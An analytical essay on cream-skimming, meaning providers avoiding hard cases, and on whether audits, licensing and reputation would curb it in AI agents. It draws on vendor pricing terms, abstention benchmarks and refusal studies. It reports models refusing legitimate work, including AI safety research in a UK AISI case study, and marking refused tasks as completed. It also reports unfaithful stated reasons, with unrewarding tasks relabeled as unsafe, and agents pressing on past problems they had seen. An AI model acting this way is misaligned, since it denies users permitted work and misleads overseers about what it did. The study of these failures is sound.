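# Licensing, audit and reputation as remedies for hard-case avoidance by AI agents

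## Cream-skimming by professionals and the remedies against it

Cream-skimming means taking easy or profitable cases and turning away hard ones to look better or earn more. Doctors, lawyers, insurers and schools can all do it, because they have some choice over whom they serve and they benefit from good results. Societies have responded with duties to serve, audits, published results and revocable licenses. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, have begun to do similar work, and it is an open question which of these remedies would work on them.

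A hard case is a legitimate request that is unlikely to succeed or costs a lot to serve, whatever its value to the person who makes it. Difficulty and value often go together. A frail heart patient, for example, is a hard case but may also have the most to gain from an operation. A provider who does not want to refuse such a patient openly can instead skimp, which means accepting a hard case but giving it less effort than it needs.

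In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish report cards on heart bypass surgery, which listed the results of named hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. The surgeons were reporting on themselves, but cardiologists, who have to find surgeons for their patients, gave a similar account, with 59% saying that severely ill candidates had become harder to place. Refusing such patients differs from skimping, in which a surgeon would operate on a frail patient but give her the same brief aftercare as everybody else.

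Injured people in the United States usually hire a lawyer on a contingency fee, under which the lawyer takes a share of any winnings, often a third, and earns nothing if the case is lost. Kritzer, in *Seven Dogged Myths Concerning Contingency Fees* (2002), likens these lawyers to portfolio managers who invest their time in risky cases. The Wisconsin lawyers in Kritzer's survey accepted about 34% of the people who contacted them, and the few with more than a thousand contacts a year accepted 8%. Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues, in *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, expected a contingency lawyer with more work than time to put too little work into some cases already accepted in order to work on others that promise more money. Calandrillo and colleagues (2024) argue that the fee also gives lawyers too strong a reason to settle cases that their clients would do better to take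 to trial.

A health insurer that receives a fixed premium per member earns more on a healthy member than on one with kidney disease. If the law forbids it to refuse people with kidney disease, it can still leave the best kidney specialists out of its network and hope those people enroll elsewhere. It can also skimp by enrolling them and then approving less treatment than they need. The health economist Newhouse describes a trade-off between efficiency and selection. The more of the cost of care insurers or doctors bear at the time of use, the more reason they have to avoid both waste and sick patients.

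### The decision to accept or decline

A simple rule covers all these examples. A provider who looks only to its own payoff accepts a case if

pR − (1 − p)L − c

exceeds the payoff from declining. Here p is the chance of success, R the reward for success, L the loss from failure (a worse record, an angry client) and c the cost of the effort.

Suppose a provider earns R = 10 for a success, loses L = 2 for a failure, and gets 0 for declining a case. An easy case, with success probability p = 0.9 and cost c = 1, yields 9 − 0.2 − 1 = 7.8. A hard case, with p = 0.3 and c = 4, yields 3 − 1.4 − 4 = −2.4, so the provider declines it. The calculation ignores the client's benefit. If success is worth 20 to the client with the easy case and 100 to the client with the hard one, their expected benefits are 18 and 30, so the provider turns away the client who would gain more.

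The reward for the hard case would have to rise from 10 to 18 for the provider to break even. A provider with a full waiting room would need more. If an hour on the hard case displaces an easy one, declining is worth 7.8 rather than 0, and the reward would have to reach 44.

The same arithmetic explains skimping. Suppose a provider must accept the hard case but could cut its effort from 4 to 1, which would halve the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.15. Its payoff would be 1.5 − 1.7 − 1 = −1.2, half the loss from doing the job properly.

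Not every refusal is harmful. In *Competition and Contingency Fees*, Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026) report an estimate that most medical malpractice lawyers reject between 95% and 99% of the cases they evaluate. They still regard screening by injury lawyers as generally useful, because it favors badly hurt people with sound claims, but they find it hard to justify when doctors screen out the patients most likely to die. A low p in a lawsuit often means that the claim is weak, whereas in surgery it means that the patient is very ill, which is no reason to refuse treatment.

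The contrast is less sharp than that, though. Lawyers in Kritzer's survey attributed 47% of their refusals to doubts about liability, but another 17% to inadequate damages alone, where the claim may be valid but too small to pay. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar themselves worry about long-shot lawsuits that would benefit society. In medicine, a shift toward healthier patients could do good if surgeons had been operating on too many people whom surgery could not help. Dranove and colleagues allow for this possibility, but found worse health outcomes after the report cards, particularly among sicker patients. A high refusal rate therefore proves little by itself, but it is a reason to examine which cases a provider refused.

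### Why correcting for difficulty is not enough

One remedy is risk adjustment, which corrects a provider's results or pay for its case mix, the distribution of difficulty among the cases it receives or accepts. A common measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the provider's actual successes by the successes an average provider would have had with the same cases. If a surgeon saved 93 of 100 patients and an average surgeon would have saved 90 of them, the ratio is about 1.03. Health insurance schemes use risk adjustment to pay insurers more for sicker members.

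Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons can still select patients under perfect risk adjustment, even though treating a frail patient should then not count against the surgeon.

Providers know more about their patients than auditors, who can adjust only for what is in their data. For example, two patients may both be listed as diabetic, each with a predicted survival of 95%. After examining them, the surgeon would put one at 98% and the other, whose diabetes is far advanced, at 88%. Accepting only the first improves the surgeon's risk-adjusted results without any improvement in skill.

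Weak providers can also avoid detection by taking easy cases. Suppose a good surgeon loses 1 in 100 healthy patients and a poor one loses 2, while among severely ill patients they lose 10 and 25 in 100. Nobody could tell the two surgeons apart with any confidence after each had treated a hundred healthy patients, but almost anyone could after a hundred severely ill ones. The poor surgeon therefore benefits from treating only healthy patients, even if the analysts' data are complete. The argument holds only if good and poor providers differ more on hard cases. Dranove and colleagues' evidence for this is that sick patients will pay more and travel further to reach a high-quality hospital, which they acknowledge is circumstantial.

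Finally, a few unlucky results can ruin a provider, so cautious providers have a reason to avoid high-risk patients even though the risk adjustment may be right on average. A surgeon with twenty patients who each face a 20% risk of death should expect four deaths, but will see seven or more about 9% of the time by chance. With twenty patients at a 2% risk, three deaths more than expected happen less than once in a thousand times. A surgeon loses more from falling to the bottom of a published table, and from the newspaper story that follows, than they would gain from an equally lucky year.

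Better data would help with the first of these problems, and larger samples would ease the other two. Dranove and colleagues note that the small samples behind many report cards make those two worse.

### The usual remedies

A duty to serve requires a provider to accept any client who meets stated conditions, as the cab-rank rule does for English barristers. In the decision rule, this duty adds a penalty for declining. If the penalty is certain and greater than 2.4, the provider in the example does better to take the hard case than to decline it, but does better still to take it and skimp on it.

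A case-mix audit compares the cases a provider accepted with the cases it could have accepted. The second group is usually hard to identify, because few providers keep a record of the clients they turned away. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing bypass patients with all elderly heart attack patients, a group whose composition surgeons can barely influence.

Publishing results lets clients avoid weak providers and gives providers a reason to improve. It also raises both the reward R and the loss L, which widens the gap in expected payoff between easy and hard cases. Each extra unit of reward adds 0.9 to the expected payoff of an easy case but only 0.3 to that of a hard one, and each extra unit of loss subtracts 0.1 from the easy case and 0.7 from the hard one. Without good risk adjustment, publishing results can therefore lead providers to avoid hard cases, which a duty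 to serve is meant to prevent.

Finally, licensing lets an authority end a provider's right to practice. This deters professionals because they would lose years of income and standing.

### What is different about AI agents

When a surgeon turns a patient away, one person has made the choice and can bear the penalty. With an AI agent, the penalty could fall on the developer, the model version, the deployer or the instance. The developer is the organization that trains a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and one fixed set of trained weights is a model version. The deployer offers the model to users as a service and sets its instructions. An instance is one running copy of the model, which may last for a single conversation. If a tenants' charity offers an assistant for contesting evictions, the charity is the deployer, and the company that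 trained the underlying model is the developer. If 3,000 tenants use the assistant one evening, they are using 3,000 instances of one model version, and all of those instances will share any tendency to brush off complicated evictions.

European law draws a similar distinction but defines both roles more broadly. The EU's AI Act, as tabulated by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes, so a firm that uses an agent only in its back office counts too. The units can be hard to separate even within a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which of these things is the individual, discusses services that route one conversation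 between a standard model and a reasoning model. A refusal in such a conversation may involve two model versions.

How far the human remedies transfer to AI agents depends on four features of the agents: they leave detailed logs, they can be copied, their developer controls their training, and they have no license or career to lose.

Logs help auditors of AI agents because a deployer can store every request, including those the agent declined. Auditors of surgeons lack the equivalent records of patients who were turned away. A large volume of cases also helps, since luck largely averages out over a hundred thousand of them. However, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described proposals for identifiers that distinguish individual agent instances and for auditable logs of what agents do, and judged it too early to say whether they would work at scale. Kolt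 (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that capable agents may be too fast and too numerous for people to monitor cheaply, and that other AI agents could have the same faults if they took over the monitoring.

Copying an AI agent can remove the capacity limit that a professional with a full waiting room faces. Where computing power is available, another instance can take the hard case without displacing an easy one. But copying also weakens any penalty that attaches to an identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people cannot easily change their bodies and social ties to escape a sanction, while a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire fresh credentials. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either work honestly to keep its reputation or exploit it for a single gain and restart from a penalized position.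 Reputation restrains the agent only if the lost future business and the cost of restarting together outweigh that gain. The model concerns markets where no accountable owner stands behind the identity, so the result applies less to an assistant that a known company offers under its own name.

A developer's control over a model's training has no close human parallel. A medical school can teach a surgeon to care about frail patients, but it cannot reset what the surgeon finds rewarding. A developer can try to do roughly that with a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends for its model Claude and states that the document directly shapes the model's behavior, though it concedes that training models is difficult. This control can also do damage, because a developer that rewards completed tasks and penalizes failures may set R and L for the model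 much as a crude report card sets them for a surgeon.

Scholars disagree most about how to deter an agent that has no license or career to lose. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so it is unclear how fines or disgrace would deter them, and that building such self-interest into them would create conflicts with the people they serve. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, reply in effect that an agent need not value money to be deterred. It pursues goals and adapts to obstacles, so a sanction that interferes with its goals should change its behavior, provided that the sanction applies to the right entity. That condition is hard to meet in cream-skimming, because an instance that declines a tenant's case and ends with the conversation has no later cases to lose. The developer and the deployer outlast the conversation and have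 customers and a reputation to protect.

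## How AI agents come to turn away hard cases

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's AI agent that a sofa arrived with a cracked frame, that the delivery firm denies causing the damage and that the return period ended yesterday. The chat ends without a refund. Perhaps the company that sells the agent earns nothing from long disputes, or the shop has a rule that sends damage claims to a slow queue. Or the model may have learned in training to avoid requests like this one. Hard cases can be turned away because of the contract, the routing rules or the model, and the customer sees much the same thing each time. The designer of a remedy has to find the cause, because retraining the model will not change the shop's rule, and a better contract may leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

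### Contracts that pay per resolved case

Customer service agents are the nearest AI counterpart to the contingency-fee lawyer. A vendor supplies the agent to a business, the deployer, and charges it only for conversations that the agent resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome for Fin, the agent of the company formerly called Intercom. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per resolution for its ready-made Help Agent. Zendesk now quotes prices through its sales staff, but AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists $1.50 per automated resolution. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* reports that in April 2026 HubSpot went from charging $1 per conversation its agent handled to $0.50 per conversation it resolved.

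Under these terms, the vendor pays for the computing in a failed conversation and earns nothing. Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift* quotes an editor, Peter Chittum, who concludes that the pricing model is viable only if computing is cheap and the agent usually succeeds. In the decision rule from the previous section, R is the price of a resolution, L is close to zero and c is the cost of computing. A case that needs $1.20 of computing loses money at Fin's price even if success is certain, so the vendor would do better to hand it to a person immediately.

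Ordinary conversations probably cost far less than that. If an attempt costs 5 cents, a vendor should profit on average from trying any case with more than about a 5% chance of success, whereas a lawyer whose hours are expensive has to be much choosier. Payment per resolution therefore gives a vendor only a weak reason to refuse cases outright. It could give a strong reason to skimp on them, depending on what counts as a resolution.

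### What counts as resolved

Fin counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. When the agent runs on another company's help desk, Fin waits 24 hours before counting a customer's silence as a resolution. It bills for a frustrated customer who gives up, but not for one who asks for a person. The deployer has some protection, because by default the agent escalates without charge when it detects frustration, and Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

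Salesforce executive Prasad Raje explained the company's formula for billing sessions to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session is billable if it has at least two turns, the customer's last feedback is not explicitly negative, and either the customer never escalated to a human or the last feedback was explicitly positive. A customer who goes quiet for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, counts as resolved. Salesforce advertises that there is no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under this formula the customer has to say that they are unhappy. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje answered that the company cannot see why people leave.

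Zendesk has the strictest test for a billable resolution. Under the tiers it introduced on May 18, 2026, a conversation must first go 72 hours without a follow-up. A language model then checks whether the agent dealt with the request. Zendesk charges for conversations that pass this check, which it calls "verified" resolutions, but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained".

| Vendor | List price per resolution | Customer asks for a person | Customer gives up silently |
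|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Free | Billed |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | Free, unless the last feedback is explicitly positive | Billed after two hours (chat) or ten minutes (voice) |
| Zendesk | $1.50 | Free | Billed only if an AI check passes the conversation |

The Pricing Conundrum doubts that even the AI check can tell a satisfied shopper from one who gave up. That seems too pessimistic, since a transcript will often show that an answer missed the question, though not that a plausible answer failed when the customer tried it. Zendesk also has a conflict of interest, because it supplies both the agent and the checker and loses revenue whenever a conversation fails the check.

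The definition matters because it can reverse the vendor's best choice. Suppose a vendor charges Fin's price for a hard case (the other figures here are invented). A thorough attempt costs 25 cents in computing and solves the problem 40% of the time, while a quick generic answer costs 5 cents and solves it 10% of the time. If the vendor could bill only for solved problems, the thorough attempt would earn about 15 cents on average after computing costs, and the quick answer about 5. Now suppose that half of the customers with an unsolved problem leave without saying so, and that the vendor bills for them too. The thorough attempt then earns 44 cents and the quick answer 49. Handing the case to a person earns nothing, so the vendor earns the most by giving the quick answer. If a check stopped the vendor from billing for four in five of the customers who left with an unsolved problem, the thorough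 attempt would again earn more, at 21 cents against 14.

According to Sher's account, Fin earns nothing if it asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, but it earns 99 cents if it gives an answer and the customer never replies. Hard cases are the most likely to need a question first. Fin also bills a conversation as resolved when a customer asks for a person, receives a request for further details and then stops replying, if the deployer has switched on the setting that collects those details.

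The pricing term that most directly rewards turning away a case is Fin's charge for a "procedure handoff". A deployer can write a procedure, a set of steps for the agent to follow, that ends by passing the customer to a member of staff. Fin charges 99 cents when the agent completes the procedure, the same as when it solves the problem. This is reasonable when the agent has done useful work, such as checking an order and collecting photographs of the damage. But the vendor earns the same fee if a procedure hands over customers whom the agent could have helped.

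Charging for work rather than results shifts the incentive to avoid hard cases from the vendor to the deployer. Under Salesforce's alternative scheme, Flex Credits, each standard action by the agent costs the deployer 10 cents. In Salesforce's example, booking an appointment takes five actions and costs 50 cents, while answering a simple question costs 10 cents. The vendor therefore earns more from a complicated case, and the deployer saves money by sending it elsewhere. Prices that vary with difficulty might solve this, but Zendesk's tiers depend on how a conversation ended, so a password reset and a long billing dispute fall in the same tier if both pass the check.

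### Rules that route and escalate

The deployer usually decides which requests the agent may handle and when it must pass them on. The furniture shop could tell its agent to hand over every damage claim, or only those above $500. It might do so because staff have the authority to make exceptions, because it fears an expensive mistake, or because it wants the agent's results to look good. Customers see a transfer message whatever the reason. They may see even less if no staff are free, because Salesforce's agent then opens a case and the customer waits.

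Handing over a hard case is often the right decision. A customer who has missed the deadline for returning a sofa is better served by a person who can waive the deadline than by an agent that can only state it. Handoffs do harm when the queue to reach a person is so slow that customers drop their claims. An auditor can't detect this from the wording of the handoff rule and would have to track what happens to customers afterward.

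Billing terms can affect how a deployer writes such rules. Fin charges for a handoff that is part of a procedure, but not for one triggered by an account-wide escalation rule. A shop can therefore save 99 cents per damage claim by putting the handoff instruction in its account-wide rules. The customer reaches the same person either way, though perhaps with less preparation under the account-wide rule.

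Routing also changes the figures managers use to judge an agent. For example, an agent that resolves 80% of 700 simple conversations and 20% of 300 hard ones has an overall resolution rate of 62%. If the shop sends the hard ones straight to staff, its rate rises to 80%, although the agent is no better. A manager with a target for that rate benefits from this routing whether or not it helps customers.

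The automated resolution rate can also rise without any change in routing. Zendesk told deployers in *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) that their rate might go up because it would now include contained conversations as well as verified ones. With 45 verified and 15 contained conversations out of 100, the rate goes from 45% to 60%. Zendesk still bills only for the 45, but a deployer who watches the rate will give the agent credit for conversations that did not pass Zendesk's own check.

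Sales agents turn people away openly. Fin's sales agent checks prospects against the deployer's criteria, and Sher lists a charge of $9.99 for each prospect the agent qualifies and $0.99 for each one it disqualifies. Fin is paid about ten times as much for an acceptance as for a rejection, so it has a financial interest in letting doubtful prospects through. The deployer, however, worries that its sales staff will spend time on people who never buy.

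Some requests go to staff for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Zendesk, for example, lets deployers pause the agent once they have used up their allowance of resolutions, which sends more requests to staff. An auditor comparing handoffs across a year could easily mistake this increase for the agent turning away hard cases.

### Tendencies that models learn in training

A model can also decline a task when no contract or rule gives it a reason to. This is called abstention, and it includes refusing, saying "I don't know" and asking for clarification. The question is whether agents abstain too much or too little.

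Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces, where the agents could use tools such as email, file storage and bank transfers. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on a policy document and asks the agent to confirm first that the approved version dates from 2024. In the first task, the records agree and the agent should act. In the second, the document's own data give 2024 but the official registry gives 2025, so the agent should abstain and tell the user.

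An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. This scoring prevents an agent from looking careful by refusing everything or capable by attempting everything, as it can in simpler tests.

No model got 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have left alone. If acting and abstaining were unrelated abilities, the models would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591), close to the actual average. A model's success at a task therefore barely predicts whether it will notice when the same task has gone wrong.

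The two leading models had the same combined score but opposite strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and 65.4% of those it should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better on the tasks it should have left alone. A deployer who saw only the combined score would not know that Gemini tends to proceed and Claude tends to abstain.

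Most of these agents attempted too much rather than too little. They carried on in about 22% of the runs where they should have abstained, and in a small share of those they also told the user that they had declined. In another 18%, they took no harmful action but never said that they were stopping. Carelessness explains more of these failures than ignorance does. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light only during the work, the agents had seen it and went ahead anyway.

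These results bear only indirectly on cream-skimming. A task with contradictory records is not a hard case in the sense used here, because no amount of effort would make it right to proceed. The legitimate task in each pair is a better guide to wrongful refusal. The agents failed 19% of these tasks, but that figure includes botched attempts as well as refusals, so they wrongly refused at most about one in five. The tasks were also synthetic, each model tried each one only once, and developers have released newer models since.

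Liu and colleagues also review evidence that models refuse both too much and too little. Two benchmarks, OR-Bench and XSTest, found that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. A third, ToolBeHonest, found that leading models recognized only 37% to 45% of tasks that their tools could not solve. The same model might refuse a harmless question because it sounds dangerous and then confidently attempt an impossible booking. A claim that agents are too cautious or too bold is therefore of little use unless it specifies the type of task.

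A refusal that comes from training need not benefit anyone. It may be a side effect of rewards the developer set for another purpose. The user sees only an apology or a statement that the task is impossible. The tendency to refuse seems adjustable. Between generations, Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

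### How payment could reach the model

The vendors' terms show what is profitable for a vendor, but neither the terms nor these test results show a deployed agent choosing cases by what they pay. It is an inference that vendors or their agents act on that incentive, and a model answering a customer does not normally know what the conversation will earn.

Payment could still influence the model through training. Fin runs on Apex, a model the company built for customer support. Salesforce (2026), which has agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, promotes Apex for its high resolution rates. The same firm sells resolutions and trains the model that produces them. If it trained the model on billed outcomes, a customer who gave up without saying so would count as a success, and the model could learn to make more customers give up without anyone intending it. A firm that cared about renewals would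 have good reason to avoid this, since deployers can read every conversation they paid for.

To select cases by payoff, an agent also needs some idea of which ones will fail. The agents in Liu and colleagues' tests were poor at recognizing flawed tasks, which suggests that they would select badly on their own, although predicting failure on a sound but difficult task is a different skill. A vendor or deployer has an easier job. It can look through last month's conversations, see that damage claims take a long time and rarely end well, and write one rule that turns them all away. On present evidence, such a rule is a more plausible cause of hard-case avoidance than selection by the agent itself.

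An experiment could separate the effect of payment terms in an agent's instructions from the effect of training on those terms. Researchers would give the same agent the same cases under different payment terms, once with the terms in its instructions and once after training on them. They would then compare which cases it declined and how much work it put into the rest. Liu and colleagues' benchmark offered no reward for declining, so an agent that attempted nearly everything there might behave differently if declining a case earned more than failing it.

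## Telling a justified refusal from an excuse

An agent that declines a request usually gives a reason, and often the reason is sound. An assistant for tenants should refuse to forge a rent receipt, however easy the forgery would be. But if the same assistant advises tenants on simple disputes all day and turns down a rent dispute that goes back four years because it "cannot give legal advice", that looks like relabeling, which means describing an unrewarding task as unsafe, out of scope or impossible in order to decline it.

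People make excuses of this kind when the facts allow them. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) asked laboratory participants to value risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They responded to both risks similarly when their own money was not competing with the charity's, but when they had to choose between the two, they used the risk to the charity's payment as an excuse not to give. Villeval and co-authors found that people will use any kind of uncertainty as an excuse. Hard cases are nearly always uncertain, so an agent that had learned to avoid them would usually have a plausible excuse.

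### Why the stated reason is weak evidence

Medical researchers learned long ago not to rely on what providers say about which patients they accept. Rankin, Mosier-Mills and colleagues (2022), in *Secret shopper studies*, describe research in which callers pose as patients and try to book an appointment. In one such study, researchers asked orthopedic surgeons' offices about Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The offices gave different answers to a faxed survey than to a caller who claimed to have Medicaid.

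Models' accounts of their own behavior have a similar weakness. Researchers have tested these accounts by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews these experiments and reports that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions where the prompt could conflict with what the model knew. Only GPT-4o showed a statistically reliable link between its stated reasoning and its decision. These experiments concern answers rather than refusals, but a model that misreports its reasons for answering may well do the same when it refuses.

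The reason given for a refusal can also depend more on the model than on the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the refusals of 16 models by the reason given. About 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed the model was unable to comply. All the models received the same 200 prompts, yet GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals. The 1% figure doesn't show how often agents claim inability when they decline hard but legitimate work, because the study kept only prompts that a safety classifier had labeled unsafe.

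Some claims of inability are plainly doubtful. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that repeatedly called a function unavailable when the user asked it to assess its own provider, although it assessed other companies without difficulty. This is one author's reading of a single 86-turn conversation, so it does not show how common the problem is.

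A more dependable check is to change the factor the agent called decisive and see whether its behavior changes to match, which *Position* (2026) describes as a way to test a model's reasoning. If an assistant says it declined a case because the file contains medical records, it should accept the same case without them. If it still declines, the medical records were not the whole explanation.

### Four causes of a wrong refusal

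An agent may wrongly refuse a request because its safety rule is too broad, it underestimates its own ability, it objects to the task's purpose, or the task brings it no reward. Only the last of these is cream-skimming. A developer can narrow a safety rule or give the agent better information about its tools, but neither change would help if the agent declines hard cases to protect its success rate.

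In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) provide evidence of overly broad refusal rules. They asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that did not deserve obedience, because they were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, counting responses that offered sympathy or general information but left the user unable to do what they asked. Even where helping required no dangerous knowledge, the models refused 59.6% of the time. They were more willing to help users evade indefensible rules than fair ones, helping with 24.6% of such requests compared with 4.2% for fair rules. In more than half of the refusals involving an indefensible rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance and declined anyway.

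The 75.4% figure from Pattison and colleagues describes blatant injustices in which the user wants to break the rule, so it does not estimate how often models turn away people with ordinary grievances. A language model wrote the 1,290 cases. Each user had to ask for help evading the rule, rather than help with a complaint or an appeal, and the wording forced the model being tested either to help or to refuse. An automated filter then removed cases in which a reasonable person could defend the rule.

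A safety mechanism can also react to details that have nothing to do with danger. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models choices between a sure outcome and a fifty-fifty gamble. In one task, the outcome was the share of decisions that an AI system could make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused this task in 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first, but in only 1% when it described the sure option first. The refusals came from a safety filter, without a stated reason, and neither the gamble's expected value nor its spread explained them. The 89% is an extreme result for one model on one task, which Mikaelson and colleagues singled out from a set of 21. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, refused none of roughly 18,000 calls each. Still, anyone comparing refusal rates could mistake an effect of text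 order for a difference in willingness.

Mistaken beliefs about ability are harder to catch. Like the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, coding agents tend to attempt too much. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini left it alone in 61.5% of runs at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, which suggests that agents need to be told that declining is acceptable.

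*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) offers a way to construct such tests. It takes a task that an agent can solve and removes a tool that the solution depends on, so the agent should stop. Running both versions of the task could also expose needless refusals, since an agent that claims to lack the means when it has all its tools is either wrong about its ability or making an excuse.

### Objections to the task: the AISI case study

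The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has documented refusals of legitimate work in unusual detail. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would secretly sabotage AI safety research. The study confirmed no sabotage, but two of the four models often refused to do the research.

Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the simulation by playing the users and inventing the results of the assistant's tool calls. The researchers varied four factors:

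- The aim of the research. Some aims concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to raise false alarms about wrongdoing. Others were general, such as improving its mathematics.
- The activity, for example writing training data, summarizing experiments or choosing a system to monitor a model.
- The threat of replacement. The research concerned either the assistant's own model or a different one.
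- Autonomy. The assistant either worked alone or helped a user.

The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused much more often than the other two, and they gave three main kinds of reason. In some cases they objected to the direction of the research, for instance on the grounds that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In others they said an AI system should not take part in its own training. They also refused some tasks as too broad and consequential to carry out without more human oversight, and sometimes offered recommendations instead.

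Whether these two models refused depended largely on the aim of the research, and they refused far more often when the aim was related to safety than when it was general. Removing the threat of replacement made no difference to the overall refusal rate. This counts against the second reason, because a model that objected to taking part in its own training should have refused less when the research concerned a different model. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model could switch to another objection or see any new model as its possible replacement.

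The choice of scenarios probably inflated the refusal rates and the contrast between models. Souly and colleagues picked the safety-related aims to provoke unusual behavior, after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 behaved. The model running the simulation also had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound objectionable. It turned one mathematics task into a task about teaching models to do pupils' homework.

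When the assistant worked alone, it had a tool for reporting that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused tasks by using this tool without attempting them. A count of completed tasks would have included these refusals. The models may not have meant to deceive, since reporting completion was apparently the only way to end the run, and they otherwise received automatic prompts to continue. After two or three such prompts, they sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it. A deployer could reduce the ambiguity by giving agents a separate way to decline.

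The case study shows models refusing legitimate work, but it does not show that they refused for a payoff, because Souly and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the tasks or what the assistant would gain from them. An incident outside the experiment also suggests that difficulty was not the cause. When a researcher gave Sonnet 4.5 the trivial task of reformatting some text that described the scenarios, it refused because the research involved deception.

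The pattern has since faded. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports almost no refusals by Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in a later round with 297 scenarios. A finding about why one model version refuses may therefore not apply to the next.

### Avoidance of unrewarding work

The closest evidence of avoidance comes from experiments that let models choose between tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) offered 20 models a short or a long version of the same task and had them do the one they picked. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same length of output, the models generally chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium.

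In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. An unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, so the models would choose that question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A high risk of causing harm lowered the rating by 120 points, so they would still choose a risky question about a third of the time. The risky questions were fairly mild, because Wang and colleagues had removed harmful ones from their pool of real questions. Even so, an agent with these preferences would have a motive to call an awkward question unsafe.

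Wang and colleagues made models choose between two tasks with equal rewards, so a preference for one task doesn't show that a model would refuse the other. They also cite an attempt to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences, which had no reliable effect. *Social Priors* (2026) is more relevant to refusal because it lets models opt out and changes only who benefits from a task. The same tedious job may help a user, serve the model's own interest or produce something that nobody will read. If a model opted out more often when nobody would read the result, it would be responding to the value of the work rather than to its danger or difficulty.

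### A matched-task test

A test for excuses should change one feature of a request at a time. *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access* (Kreuzenbeck and Angerer, 2026) did something close to this with 492 specialist practices in Berlin. It compared the first free appointment for two invented patients, one with public insurance and one with private insurance, which generally pays doctors more. The average wait was 50.4 days with public insurance and 22.6 days with private. Both patients sought the same kind of appointment, so medical need cannot explain the difference. The sample included only practices that offered online appointments to both groups, so the study measures delay but not outright refusal. The patients also differed in age and sex, and the researchers tried to check whether this mattered by swapping the patients' insurance on some of the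 listings.

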